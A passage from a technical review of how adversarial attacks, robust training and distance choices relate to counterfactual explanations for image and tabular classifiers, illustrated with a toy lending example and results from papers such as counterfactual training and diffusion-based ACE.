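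The remaining transfer, in the other direction, is a score proposed by Sharma and colleagues that uses counterfactuals to measure a model's robustness. Freiesleben says that this won't work for tabular data, and the definitions suggest why. A toy applicant at $(1.55, 1.75)$ is only 0.07 away from approval. If the bank's line is right, this applicant is a borderline case, and the short distance is not evidence of a weakness in the model. A tiny change to a photograph rarely alters what it shows, so for images a short distance usually does point to an error.

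Adversarial examples and counterfactuals are defined differently, but that difference can't by itself rule out transferring a method, because an algorithm designed to find one may also find the other. It does mean that anyone who uses an attack to find a counterfactual needs to check whether a nearer one exists, whether the deployed model assigns the counterfactual the desired class, and whether that class is correct.

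Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite Freiesleben when they warn in *ATEX-CF* that combining attacks with explanations is "non-trivial". Their method explains graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network partly by their links. Attacks on these models mostly add links, whereas counterfactual methods mostly delete them. In one example, a lender requires an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and exactly three connections, so deleting links can't help her. ATEX-CF takes candidate links from an attack, but its search penalises the number of changes and any unnatural change in the network's structure.

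These penalties don't test whether the new class is correct. In Alice's case, the lender's rule determines that, and a link to a billionaire would satisfy the rule as well as a link to an ordinary peer. A correct class is therefore not enough for good advice, and plausibility has to be checked separately.

### Whether defences are relevant

Freiesleben leaves defences out of the comparison, stating in a footnote, without argument, that "defense techniques are not relevant for CEs" (counterfactual explanations). This claim fits badly with the paper's explanation of why the same objective tends to produce adversarial examples for images and useful counterfactuals for tabular data.

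According to that account, training images cover a tiny part of the input space and the classes lie far apart, so the nearest input that the model puts in another class is likely to lie where the model is unreliable. Models for tabular data are often more robust in unfamiliar regions, and the features depend on each other in simpler ways. Counterfactual methods for tabular data also favour sparse changes and often add constraints that keep the result realistic. Freiesleben doubts that a better distance measure alone would solve the problem for images, because the models haven't learned the concepts people use to tell objects apart. If the model's flaws are a cause, a defence that removes some of them should change what the search returns.

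In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, none of the attacks tested on two robust networks for ImageNet photographs kept its changes invisible. The paper presents the results as counterfactual explanations because the changes are visible, regardless of whether the new labels were right. It shows these results for only two randomly chosen photographs.

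In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) adopt Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example but count any alternative within $\varepsilon$ as recourse, even if it isn't the nearest, so every adversarial example is also a case of recourse. They then look for non-adversarial recourse, meaning a nearby alternative whose new class is correct. In their scenario, a model scores loan applicants but human experts make the final decision, so advice that only improves an applicant's score is useless.

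The toy bank with stricter experts shows why Leemann and colleagues dropped the requirement of closeness. The applicant moves to $(1.6, 1.8)$ as advised, and the experts refuse. Leemann and colleagues let such a person continue in the same direction, lengthening the total change by 10% at each retry. Two retries increase the length from 1 to 1.21, just past the 1.2 that the experts require. Freiesleben's definition excludes the successful point because it isn't the model's nearest alternative. Whenever the model is more lenient than the experts in this way, the experts will refuse the nearest alternative.

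Leemann and colleagues simulated the experts because real datasets don't include expert decisions about hypothetical people. Each simulated decision was a vote among the five most similar cases in held-out data, using only some of the features. They labeled the remaining training data with these votes and trained a small neural network on it. They used four tabular datasets, covering law-school grades, credit and reoffending, to compare three counterfactual methods and three attacks.

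The PGD attack and DiCE, a counterfactual method that generates several varied suggestions, usually produced the most non-adversarial recourse. The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool often did better than the 2017 counterfactual method. However, the attacks' suggestions usually required larger changes to the input, which may explain their success. PGD, for instance, doesn't minimise distance, so it can go well past the decision boundary. Comparing suggestions that require equally large changes would show whether the attacks have any other advantage.

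Changing the distance measure had only a slight effect, while changing the model had a larger one. When Leemann and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, the accuracy of their logistic regressions fell by only 1.5% to 5%, but people needed more retries to get a correct approval. Adversarial training substantially increased the share of non-adversarial recourse on the law-school data and increased it less on the other datasets.

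This is evidence against the footnote, but it depends on the simulated experts. Leemann and colleagues expected adversarial training to help when the true class changes smoothly across the input space, and experts simulated to vote by similarity may give labels that change more smoothly than real experts' labels. *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* (2023) also treats defences as relevant, but examines their disadvantages for the person seeking recourse.

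### Defining adversarial examples by error or by size

Researchers still disagree about how to define an adversarial example. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) requires it to produce an error, as Freiesleben does. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations only by their goal. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) requires both an error and an input nearly indistinguishable from the original.

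Altmeyer and colleagues use only the size of the change, and acknowledge that this departs from Freiesleben. Their method, counterfactual training, searches for counterfactuals while the model is learning. It takes the most altered point on the search path at which every feature has changed by less than $\varepsilon$, and trains the model to predict the original class there. The model's prediction may not have changed at that point, in which case Freiesleben wouldn't even call it an alternative.

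A program can measure the size of a change without knowing the true class, so the search supplies adversarial examples for training with almost no extra effort. But this assumes that changes smaller than $\varepsilon$ don't alter the true class, which is usually a safe assumption for pixels.

It can fail for a borderline loan applicant. If the toy applicant at $(1.55, 1.75)$ raises both features by 0.05, the bank approves the loan, and this is correct if the bank's decision boundary is right. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a definition based on the size of the change counts this as an adversarial example, and training on it pushes the model to refuse someone who qualifies. How often this happens depends on $\varepsilon$ and on how many applicants are close to the true boundary.

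## Making the model robust to improve its counterfactuals

A counterfactual search looks for a small change that alters the model's output, so it may be working correctly even when it returns an absurd result. If a faint pattern of dots alters the output, the flaw is in the model. Several research groups have concluded that the solution is to train the model to be robust. They leave the search mostly unchanged and expect the counterfactuals to improve.

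Altmeyer and colleagues argue most directly for making the model robust to improve its counterfactuals. A better search can find plausible counterfactuals even for a model that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones, so a plausible explanation can hide a bad model. They would rather get plausible explanations by improving the model than by improving the explanation method.

### Patterns that people do not see

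The main theoretical support comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019), which traces adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. Training a classifier for accuracy does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any function that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an animal looks, and not just for a pixel or a column of a table. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some positive $\rho$. It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst change an attacker may make:

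$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training discourages the model from using non-robust features, because the attack in its inner step changes them so that they become evidence against the correct label.

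To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built altered versions of image datasets, including CIFAR-10. For one version, they used an adversarially trained network to make a substitute for each training image. They started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced the same response in the network's last hidden layer as the original. The substitutes therefore kept the patterns that the robust network used and few others. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way was accurate on the original test images and also considerably robust. When they made the substitutes with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

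For another version, they made a small adversarial change to each training image so that an ordinary network put it in a different class, then relabeled the image with that class. To a person, the dataset looks mislabeled, with dogs marked as cats. A network trained on it still did well on normal, correctly labeled test images. Only the small changes connected the training images to their new labels, so those changes must contain patterns that help to recognize real cats.

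A counterfactual that looks like noise may accurately describe what an ordinary model uses. The best argument for putting the defence in the model comes from Ilyas and colleagues. They conclude that imposing readable explanations on an ordinary model hides some of the patterns it relies on, and that making explanations both readable and faithful requires changing the training.

They concede that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite some that exploit no useful pattern. The distinction between what people can and can't see also isn't always clear. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them.

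Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had earlier devised an artificial problem that makes the effect easy to calculate. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals the label $y$ 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.04$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 52% of the time. The average of all of them has mean $0.04y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99.9% of the time, and an ordinary model will rely on it. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.08 can move the average to $-0.04y$, which makes the model almost always wrong. Adversarial training instead produces a model that relies on $x_1$ and is right 95% of the time, even if the attacker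 can shift each feature by any amount below 1.

For a typical example, the ordinary model's counterfactual changes 10,000 features by 0.04 each, while the robust model's changes one feature by 1, which is far easier to notice and describe. In straight-line distance, however, the ordinary model's counterfactual is 4 away and the robust model's is 1 away. The robust model was trained against many small changes, so it resists those but has no special resistance to one larger change. Tsipras and colleagues say that the right set of changes depends on the application.

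They also prove that, in this problem, any classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered data is right at most 19% of the time under attack. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that this trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification, because images of different classes that closely resemble each other are too rare to matter in the standard datasets. The argument applies less well to lending, where many applicants are close to the line between approval and rejection.

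### Perceptually aligned gradients

A gradient search moves the input in the direction that raises the target class's score fastest. For an ordinary image model, that direction consists largely of non-robust patterns, so the altered image looks like a noisy copy of the original. After adversarial training, the model no longer responds to those patterns, so the search has to change something bigger to raise the score much, and people can usually see that change.

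Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks match what people see in an image much better than those of ordinary networks. Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned, because changing an image along them towards a class adds things that people associate with that class. Tsipras and colleagues attribute this alignment to the choice of attack. The attacker may only make changes that people would ignore, so a model that learns to ignore them too becomes more like a human viewer.

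In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used one adversarially trained classifier per dataset to generate new images, fill in missing parts, sharpen blurred pictures and turn one kind of object into another. They had trained each classifier only to classify, and they performed every task by adjusting the pixels with gradient descent to raise a class score.

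Randomised smoothing can produce the same effect as adversarial training. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) applied it to a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on noisy ImageNet photographs without any attacks. They altered photographs by a straight-line distance of up to 40 to raise the score of a chosen class. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 40 is a typical change of about 0.1 to each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The smoothed network and an adversarially trained one both produced recognisable parts of the target class, while an ordinary network did not.

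More smoothing noise gave more coherent images. At a noise level of 1, the search tended to produce a single object, while at 0.25 it scattered parts of the object across the image. More noise also makes a smoothed network less accurate. Images that Kaur and colleagues generated from scratch often lacked overall coherence. A solar dish, for example, was made of several overlapping dishes. They did not know why robustness and aligned gradients occur together.

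Another reason to distrust an ordinary model's gradients is that they can change arbitrarily while the model's loss and accuracy stay the same, a result by Srinivas and Fleuret that *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class's raw score changes the gradients of those scores, but the addition cancels out when the model converts scores to probabilities. (A search that follows the probabilities is therefore unaffected by this change.) Partly for this reason, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses an adversarially trained classifier to steer an image generator.

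### Confidence away from the data

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, used robust models specifically to produce counterfactual explanations. They define a visual counterfactual as the image within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original that the model assigns to the target class $t$ with the most confidence:

$$x^{(t)} = \arg\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\;\hat p_t(z).$$

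The 2017 method searches for the smallest change that reaches the target class, whereas this one moves the full distance allowed and can go well past the decision boundary.

The search immediately reached very high confidence on an ordinary network, but it added only fine-grained noise to the image. Augustin and colleagues conclude that robustness is necessary for visual counterfactuals. This is true of an unaided search directly on pixels but too strong as a general claim, because a generative model can keep the search realistic, and later methods use a robust model's gradients to explain an ordinary one.

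Adversarial training constrains a model only near its training images. Elsewhere the model can still be confident about an image that shows no sign of the class. The method of Augustin and colleagues, RATIO, therefore adds a second term to the adversarial training objective:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon_i} L(y,f(z))\Bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon_o} L(\mathbf{1}/K,f(z))\Bigr].$$

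The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second trains the model to give each of the $K$ classes the same probability on images from outside the dataset, even under attack. For CIFAR-10, these images came from a collection of 80 million small pictures. The results on CIFAR-10 with attacks of length up to 0.5 were as follows.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average confidence on unrelated images |
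|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| RATIO, radius 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |

The counterfactuals showed pointed ears on cats, wheels on cars and antlers on deer. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training produced class features about as well as RATIO did. RATIO did better on photographs of house numbers, where its images had fewer artefacts. It also did better when the search started from an unrelated image, where the adversarially trained model became confident before strong class features appeared. So what RATIO adds to adversarial training mainly improves the match between the model's confidence and what the picture shows.

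Recognisable features already appeared at a distance of 1, and Augustin and colleagues doubt that training for robustness beyond that distance is worthwhile. On larger photographs, the counterfactuals often looked synthetic because parts of the object were in the wrong place. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 74.4%. Augustin and colleagues judged the counterfactuals by eye, so the table measures only the models.

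Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, did measure the explanations, and included tabular data. They want a counterfactual $x'$ that is probable among real examples of the target class $y'$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x'\mid y') \propto p(y'\mid x')\,p(x').$$

A classifier supplies the first factor. For the second, how realistic the input is, Schut and colleagues use an ensemble of networks trained separately on the same data. The networks tend to agree on inputs like the training data and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If their average probability for the target class is close to 1, nearly all of them must be confident in that class. Schut and colleagues can therefore drop the separate penalty for unrealistic inputs and maximise the average probability.

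Their search comes from an attack called JSMA. At each step it changes only the feature with the largest gradient, by a fixed amount, and it stops when the average probability passes a set confidence level. They also trained the networks on FGSM examples because adversarial training makes the ensemble's uncertainty more reliable and steers the networks away from noise.

Schut and colleagues scored realism by training one autoencoder on the target class and another on the original class, then dividing the first one's reconstruction error by the second's. A score below 1 means the counterfactual looks more like the target class than the original class. Their method scored 0.98 on handwritten digits, 0.89 on breast tumour measurements and 0.85 on Boston house prices. The original attack scored 1.11, 1.06 and 1.50. A rival method that uses an autoencoder in the search scored 1.12, 2.81 and 2.55,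 although they could not fully reproduce its published results.

The more realistic counterfactuals were also further from the original inputs. The total change was about twice that of the original attack on both tabular datasets, and 2.7 times as large on digits. This comparison does not isolate the effect of robustness, because the search continues until the ensemble is confident, which by itself moves the counterfactual deeper into the target class.

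In a separate experiment on the digit images, Schut and colleagues kept the search unchanged and found that adversarial training made the counterfactuals more realistic but less sparse. Adding networks to the ensemble also helped, up to a total of about ten. They did not repeat the experiment on the tabular data, where less sparse explanations would matter most to the people who have to follow them.

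### Whether aligned gradients make a model robust

If robust models have aligned gradients, training a model to have aligned gradients might make it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the model any altered images. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss for every class $t$:

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{t}\Bigl(1-\cos\bigl(\nabla_x f_t(x),\,g(x,t)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

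Here $f_t$ is the model's score for class $t$, and $g(x,t)$ is a direction that should make the image look more like that class. In the simplest versions, $g$ points from the image to a representative of the class, such as the average of the class's training images or the training image nearest to it. A more elaborate version uses a diffusion model. It takes the change that would make the image more probable as a member of the class and subtracts the change that would make it more probable as an image of any kind.

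On CIFAR-10, with attacks of length up to 0.5, a ResNet-18 had the following accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial | 86.8% | 60.8% |

On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion version was 66% accurate under attack, compared with 46% for adversarial training, and was also more accurate on unaltered images. Raising $\lambda$ made the gradients look better aligned and the model more robust. Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by inspecting the images, without a numerical measure.

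Robustness and aligned gradients therefore seem to promote each other, which gives some reason to expect that training a model for good explanations will also make it more robust.

### Counterfactual training

Counterfactual training, in which Altmeyer and colleagues search for counterfactuals while the model is learning, aims at good explanations. It needs no special network design, only a classifier that has gradients. Writing $E(x,y^+)$ for minus the model's score for the target class $y^+$, the objective for one example is

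$$\begin{aligned}\min_\theta\;& L(x,y)+\lambda_{\text{div}}\bigl[E(x^+,y^+)-E(x'_{CE},y^+)\bigr]\\&+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,L(x'_{AE},y)+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\bigl[E(x^+,y^+)^2+E(x'_{CE},y^+)^2\bigr].\end{aligned}$$

- The first term is the ordinary classification loss.
- The contrastive term compares a finished counterfactual $x'_{CE}$ with a real example $x^+$ of the target class. Minimising it raises the model's score for the real example and lowers the score for the counterfactual. As counterfactuals come to resemble real examples, the two effects cancel.
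- The adversarial term trains the model to keep the original class at an unfinished counterfactual $x'_{AE}$.
- The last term stops the scores from growing without limit, which the contrastive term would otherwise encourage.

Each feature of the unfinished counterfactual must have changed by less than $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and the toy bank's applicant at $(1,1)$ moves towards $(1.6, 1.8)$ in ten equal steps. After three steps the features have changed by 0.18 and 0.24, and a fourth step would increase the second change to 0.32. The procedure therefore trains the model to refuse an applicant at $(1.18, 1.24)$, and uses $(1.6, 1.8)$ in the contrastive term.

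Each round of training has three steps:

1. The procedure draws a sample of inputs, 5,000 for the real datasets. For each one it picks a class other than the predicted one and a real example of that class.
2. It runs a gradient search from each input, by default for up to 30 steps. It stores the unfinished counterfactual and, if the probability of the target class reaches a threshold (0.5 for most datasets), the finished one.
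3. It spreads these points over the usual small batches of training data and updates the weights using the full objective.

The search can use any gradient-based counterfactual method. Altmeyer and colleagues got the best results with ECCCo, their own earlier method, which favours inputs that are probable under the model. They got the worst results with REVISE, which searches through a separate generative model, so its counterfactuals reveal less about the classifier's mistakes. Training with REVISE often made counterfactuals less plausible.

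The contrastive term would penalise a counterfactual for differing from a real example in features that the applicant can't change. For example, a counterfactual for a young applicant can't match the age of an older customer who repaid a loan. The procedure therefore replaces the customer's age with the applicant's. It also replaces the real example's value when a feature can only rise and that value is lower than the applicant's, or when a feature can only fall and that value is higher.

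In a linear model, the contrastive term changes each weight in proportion to $x^+_d - x'_d$, the gap between the real example and the counterfactual. For a real customer of the toy bank at $(3, 3)$ and the counterfactual at $(1.6, 1.8)$, the gap is $(1.4, 1.2)$, so a training step of 0.5 on this term alone changes the weights from $(3, 4)$ to $(3.7, 4.6)$. If $x_1$ can't change, the counterfactual is $(1, 2.25)$ and the procedure moves the real customer to $(1, 3)$. The gap is then $(0, 0.75)$ and the same step changes the weights to $(3, 4.375)$. The weight on $x_1$ stays at 3, but $x_1$ now counts for less relative to $x_2$.

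Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this happens for linear classifiers if the features in each class are normally distributed, vary independently and have the same spread in every class. At least one of the other features must also be changeable and help to separate the classes. Real data about people rarely meet these conditions. Age and education, for instance, usually vary together.

### Results on nine datasets

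Altmeyer and colleagues compared counterfactual training with ordinary training on four artificial datasets with two features each, four real tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. They measured implausibility in two ways. The first is the average distance from a counterfactual to real examples of the target class. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the real examples and is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

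The table gives the change relative to ordinary training, so negative numbers are improvements. Results in brackets were not statistically significant at the 1% level. The protected features were age in the real tabular data, the first feature in the artificial data, and the top and bottom five rows of pixels in the digit images. The last column gives validity without protected features, first for ordinary and then for counterfactual training.

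| Dataset | Implausibility, first measure | Implausibility, second measure | Cost, protected features | Cost, no protected features | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | −26% | −51% | −16% | +27% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Circles | −59% | −94% | −43% | −40% | 0.51 → 1.00 |
| Moons | −20% | (−8%) | −5% | −33% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Overlapping clusters | (+2%) | (+28%) | −41% | −12% | 0.98 → 0.86 |
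| Adult | (0%) | −34% | (−4%) | (+5%) | 0.99 → 0.68 |
| California Housing | −11% | −63% | −44% | +33% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Credit Default | −10% | −50% | +18% | −27% | 1.00 → 0.72 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −25% | −66% | +22% | 1.00 → 0.94 |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | (+70%) | +35% | +41% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Average | −16% | −25% | −18% | +2% | 0.94 → 0.91 |

On the real tabular data, the improvement is at most 11% on the first measure but 25% to 63% on the second. The first measure favours the middle of a class even if no real example is there, so for a ring-shaped class, the empty centre gets the best possible score. The second measure avoids this problem, but it is useless for the digits, where the standard error is more than 200 percentage points.

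The result for overlapping clusters is discouraging for lending, where people who repay and people who default often have similar features. Altmeyer and colleagues found that few searches on these data reached high confidence thresholds during training, so the contrastive term had few counterfactuals to use. For Adult, they blame the many categorical features, which also prevented searches from finishing.

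The fall in validity makes the other columns harder to interpret, because Altmeyer and colleagues calculated cost and implausibility for valid counterfactuals only. On Credit Default, the search found valid counterfactuals for everyone under ordinary training and for 72% under counterfactual training. If the people it failed were those furthest from approval, leaving them out would lower the average cost even if nobody's recourse had become easier. This could account for some of the 27% reduction in cost without protected features.

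Altmeyer and colleagues reply that a longer search would find more valid counterfactuals, that people care about the size of the change, not the number of search steps, and that a valid counterfactual is useless if it requires an extremely large change. These points are fair, but they kept the number of steps fixed, so we don't know how many of the missing counterfactuals a longer search would recover. The overall average also understates the loss because it includes the circles dataset, where ordinary training did badly. On the four real tabular datasets alone, average validity fell from about 1.00 to 0.84.

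Cost fell by 18% on average with protected features and rose slightly without them. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute the higher cost on Credit Default and the digits to the price of plausibility: the new model no longer accepts cheap changes that look nothing like the target class. (Studies of recourse under robust models examine this price more closely.)

It is less clear whether protecting age explains the lower cost of recourse on other datasets. Making the model less sensitive to age was meant to reduce that cost for people who can't change their age. On Credit Default, measured sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero, yet the cost rose. On Give Me Some Credit, sensitivity rose from 0.16 to 0.71, yet the cost fell by 66%. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that their sensitivity measure may not suit Give Me Some Credit. On present evidence, though, the mechanism they proved for linear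 models doesn't explain the results on two of the four real tabular datasets.

Robustness improved on all the real datasets. Under FGSM and PGD attacks, the accuracy of some ordinary models dropped to almost zero, while the models from counterfactual training lost far less. Accuracy on unaltered data hardly changed, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model's accuracy there depended on meaningless associations. But the work of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that if those associations improved accuracy on new data, they were predictive, though perhaps fragile.

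### How much the adversarial term contributes

To separate the effects of the method's two main terms, Altmeyer and colleagues also trained models with only the adversarial or only the contrastive term added to the usual loss. Each term alone made counterfactuals more plausible on most datasets. At the best settings, most of the full method's gain in plausibility came from the contrastive term, which is closer to generative modelling than to security research. Its larger contribution may be partly due to its weight, which was twice that of the adversarial term (0.5 against 0.25).

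Adding the adversarial term clearly helped on Adult and the digits, where the full method did noticeably better than the contrastive term alone. This makes sense on Adult, because the adversarial term can use unfinished counterfactuals and so still works when searches fail. The adversarial term alone had mixed effects on the first measure of implausibility, but it seemed to help substantially on the real tabular datasets. On Credit Default and Give Me Some Credit, the full method made counterfactuals no more plausible than a single term did.

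For robustness, the contributions were more even. Both terms helped separately, and the combination resisted strong attacks best.

All the percentages in the table are relative to an ordinary network, which Altmeyer and colleagues call a weak baseline. The default network has one hidden layer of 32 units, which is very small by current standards. The version with only the adversarial term is a form of adversarial training, but they did not compare the method with standard PGD training or with a leading robust model. They also evaluated the models mainly with ECCCo, the same search that supplied the training counterfactuals, so a bank that uses a simpler search may see smaller gains.

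Protecting a feature doesn't help if other features predict it well, as years in employment do for age. Altmeyer and colleagues also warn that the choice of protected features can be unfair, because a model owner could use it to make decisions depend more on education or type of employment, which some groups find much harder to change.

Counterfactual training takes longer than ordinary training. For a convolutional network on the digits, it took 30 to 45 minutes instead of about 15. On the artificial datasets, using counterfactual training for only the second half of training was enough to get the improvements, so it may be possible to fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

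## Choosing a better distance for images and for tabular data

Training a model to be robust often makes it less accurate, and an organisation that wants to explain its existing model may not be free to replace it. The alternative is to keep the model and change the search for counterfactuals, by measuring distance differently or by filtering out changes that people can't see. Wachter and colleagues expected a better distance to help, but Browne and Swift doubted it. Most later work on the question concerns images.

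### What each distance favours

The toy bank's applicant at $(1, 1)$ gets different advice under each of the usual distances.

| Distance | What it measures | Nearest approval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | Number of features that change | $(1, 2.25)$, $(2.67, 1)$ and many others | 1 |
| $L_1$ | Sum of the changes | $(1, 2.25)$ | 1.25 |
| $L_2$ | Straight-line distance | $(1.6, 1.8)$ | 1 |
| $L_\infty$ | Largest single change | $(1.71, 1.71)$ | 0.71 |

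$L_0$ ignores the size of a change, so raising the second feature to 225 counts the same as raising it to 2.25. $L_0$ works better as a check on the result than as the only distance. *FASTER-CE* (2022), for example, generates a counterfactual by other means and then counts the changed features. If more than one has changed, it resets all but one chosen feature and tests whether the result is still valid.

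These differences are modest with two features but become extreme for images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose that a linear classifier's score must rise by 1,000 to change the class, and that raising any one value from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score. Raising 1,000 values from 0 to 1 would change the class, but the alteration would be easy to see. Raising every value by about 0.0066 would have the same effect on the score and be invisible, because 0.0066 is less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

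The visible change has an $L_2$ length of 31.6 and the invisible one 2.6, so a search that minimises $L_2$ picks the invisible one. The ratio is even larger under $L_\infty$, where the lengths are 1 and 0.0066. The visible change is shorter under $L_0$, and both changes have an $L_1$ length of 1,000. In a real network some values affect the score more than others, so minimising $L_1$ concentrates the change on those values, but they may be scattered specks that mean nothing to a person.

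Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, tried an $L_1$ search on handwritten digits, using an adversarially trained network. Many of their attempts failed. When they tried to turn a 5 into a 1, the result was noisy and didn't look like any digit.

A compromise is to use an exponent between 1 and 2. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) looks for the image with the highest probability of the target class within a set $L_{1.5}$ distance of the original. In the example above, the visible change has an $L_{1.5}$ length of 100 and the invisible one about 19, so the invisible change is still shorter, but by a factor of about 5 instead of 12. This remaining gap helps to explain why the method works only on robust classifiers. The best exponent seems to depend on the images, since later work on retinal photographs got its most realistic results with $L_4$.

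### Measuring the change inside a network

An early alternative was to compare two images by how a network responds to them. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, started from the observation that a small change to the input can grow as it passes through the layers of a deep network. They penalised that growth directly by minimising

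$$(M(x')-T)^2+\lambda'\sum_{l}\lVert C^{(l)}(x')-C^{(l)}(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $M$ is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so it becomes negative when the prediction changes, and $T$ is a target below zero. $C^{(l)}(x)$ is the response of layer $l$ of the explained model. The middle term keeps the altered image inside a "perceptual ball", a set of images that produce similar responses to the original in the chosen layers.

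The altered images still looked the same as the originals, but the changes were now mostly on the object, whereas an ordinary attack spreads them over the whole picture. Elliott and colleagues blurred the changes into a heat map and drew a box around the largest highlighted region. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the box missed the object 43% of the time, compared with 46% without the layer penalty. Multiplying the map by the model's gradient reduced this to 41%, compared with 44% for the best rival method. Elliott and colleagues had used half of those photographs to choose the layers, so the small advantage may be partly due to tuning.

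The perceptual ball therefore helps to show which parts of an image the model relies on, but it doesn't let a person see what would have to be different. To show that, the search must rule out invisible changes.

### Filtering an attack through a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. Jeanneret uses one as a filter between the attack and the classifier. The filter $F$ adds some noise to the altered image and lets the diffusion model remove it, which also removes most of the fine pattern that an ordinary attack produces. The method, ACE, solves

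$$\arg\min_{x'}\;L(F(x'),y')+\lambda_d\,d(x',x).$$

The attack is PGD without its usual limit on the size of the change. It computes gradients through both the filter and the classifier, so patterns that the filter erases don't help the attack. The classifier's weights stay the same.

The amount of noise is a compromise, because too little leaves the attack's pattern in the image and too much changes the picture. On small photographs of faces, Jeanneret used 5 of the diffusion model's 50 steps. Even that could alter a hairstyle when the goal was only to add a smile. A second stage therefore marks the regions that changed most, restores the original everywhere else, and uses the diffusion model to blend the two.

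Jeanneret measured realism with FID, which uses a network's responses to compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A lower score means the sets are more alike. For smiles, ACE scored 1.27 with $L_1$ distance and 1.90 with $L_2$, while DiME, an earlier diffusion method, scored 3.17. These scores are too favourable because most of each image is an untouched photograph. When Jeanneret compared the counterfactuals with photographs of other people instead, the scores were 3.97, 4.56 and 4.89 respectively. $L_1$ gave more realistic images and $L_2$ changed slightly fewer facial attributes, but the choice between them mattered less than it does without a filter.

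### Borrowing a robust model's gradient

The filter in ACE captures what realistic images look like, but not what people associate with each class. The gradients of robust classifiers do contain this information, for the reasons given in the previous section. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) uses a robust classifier to help explain an ordinary one.

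Their method adds noise to the original photograph until it is halfway to pure noise, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. At each step, the method also moves the image towards the target class and back towards the original, using $L_1$ distance to keep the changes sparse. When an ordinary classifier's gradient guided the move towards the target class, the images hardly changed.

Cone projection replaces that gradient with a robust classifier's gradient, after turning it to lie close to the ordinary one. Let $v$ be the explained model's gradient and $w$ the robust model's, both scaled to length 1. If the angle between them is at most $\alpha$, the method uses $w$. Otherwise it uses

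$$\langle u,w\rangle\,u,\qquad u=\cos\alpha\; v+\sin\alpha\; w_\perp,$$

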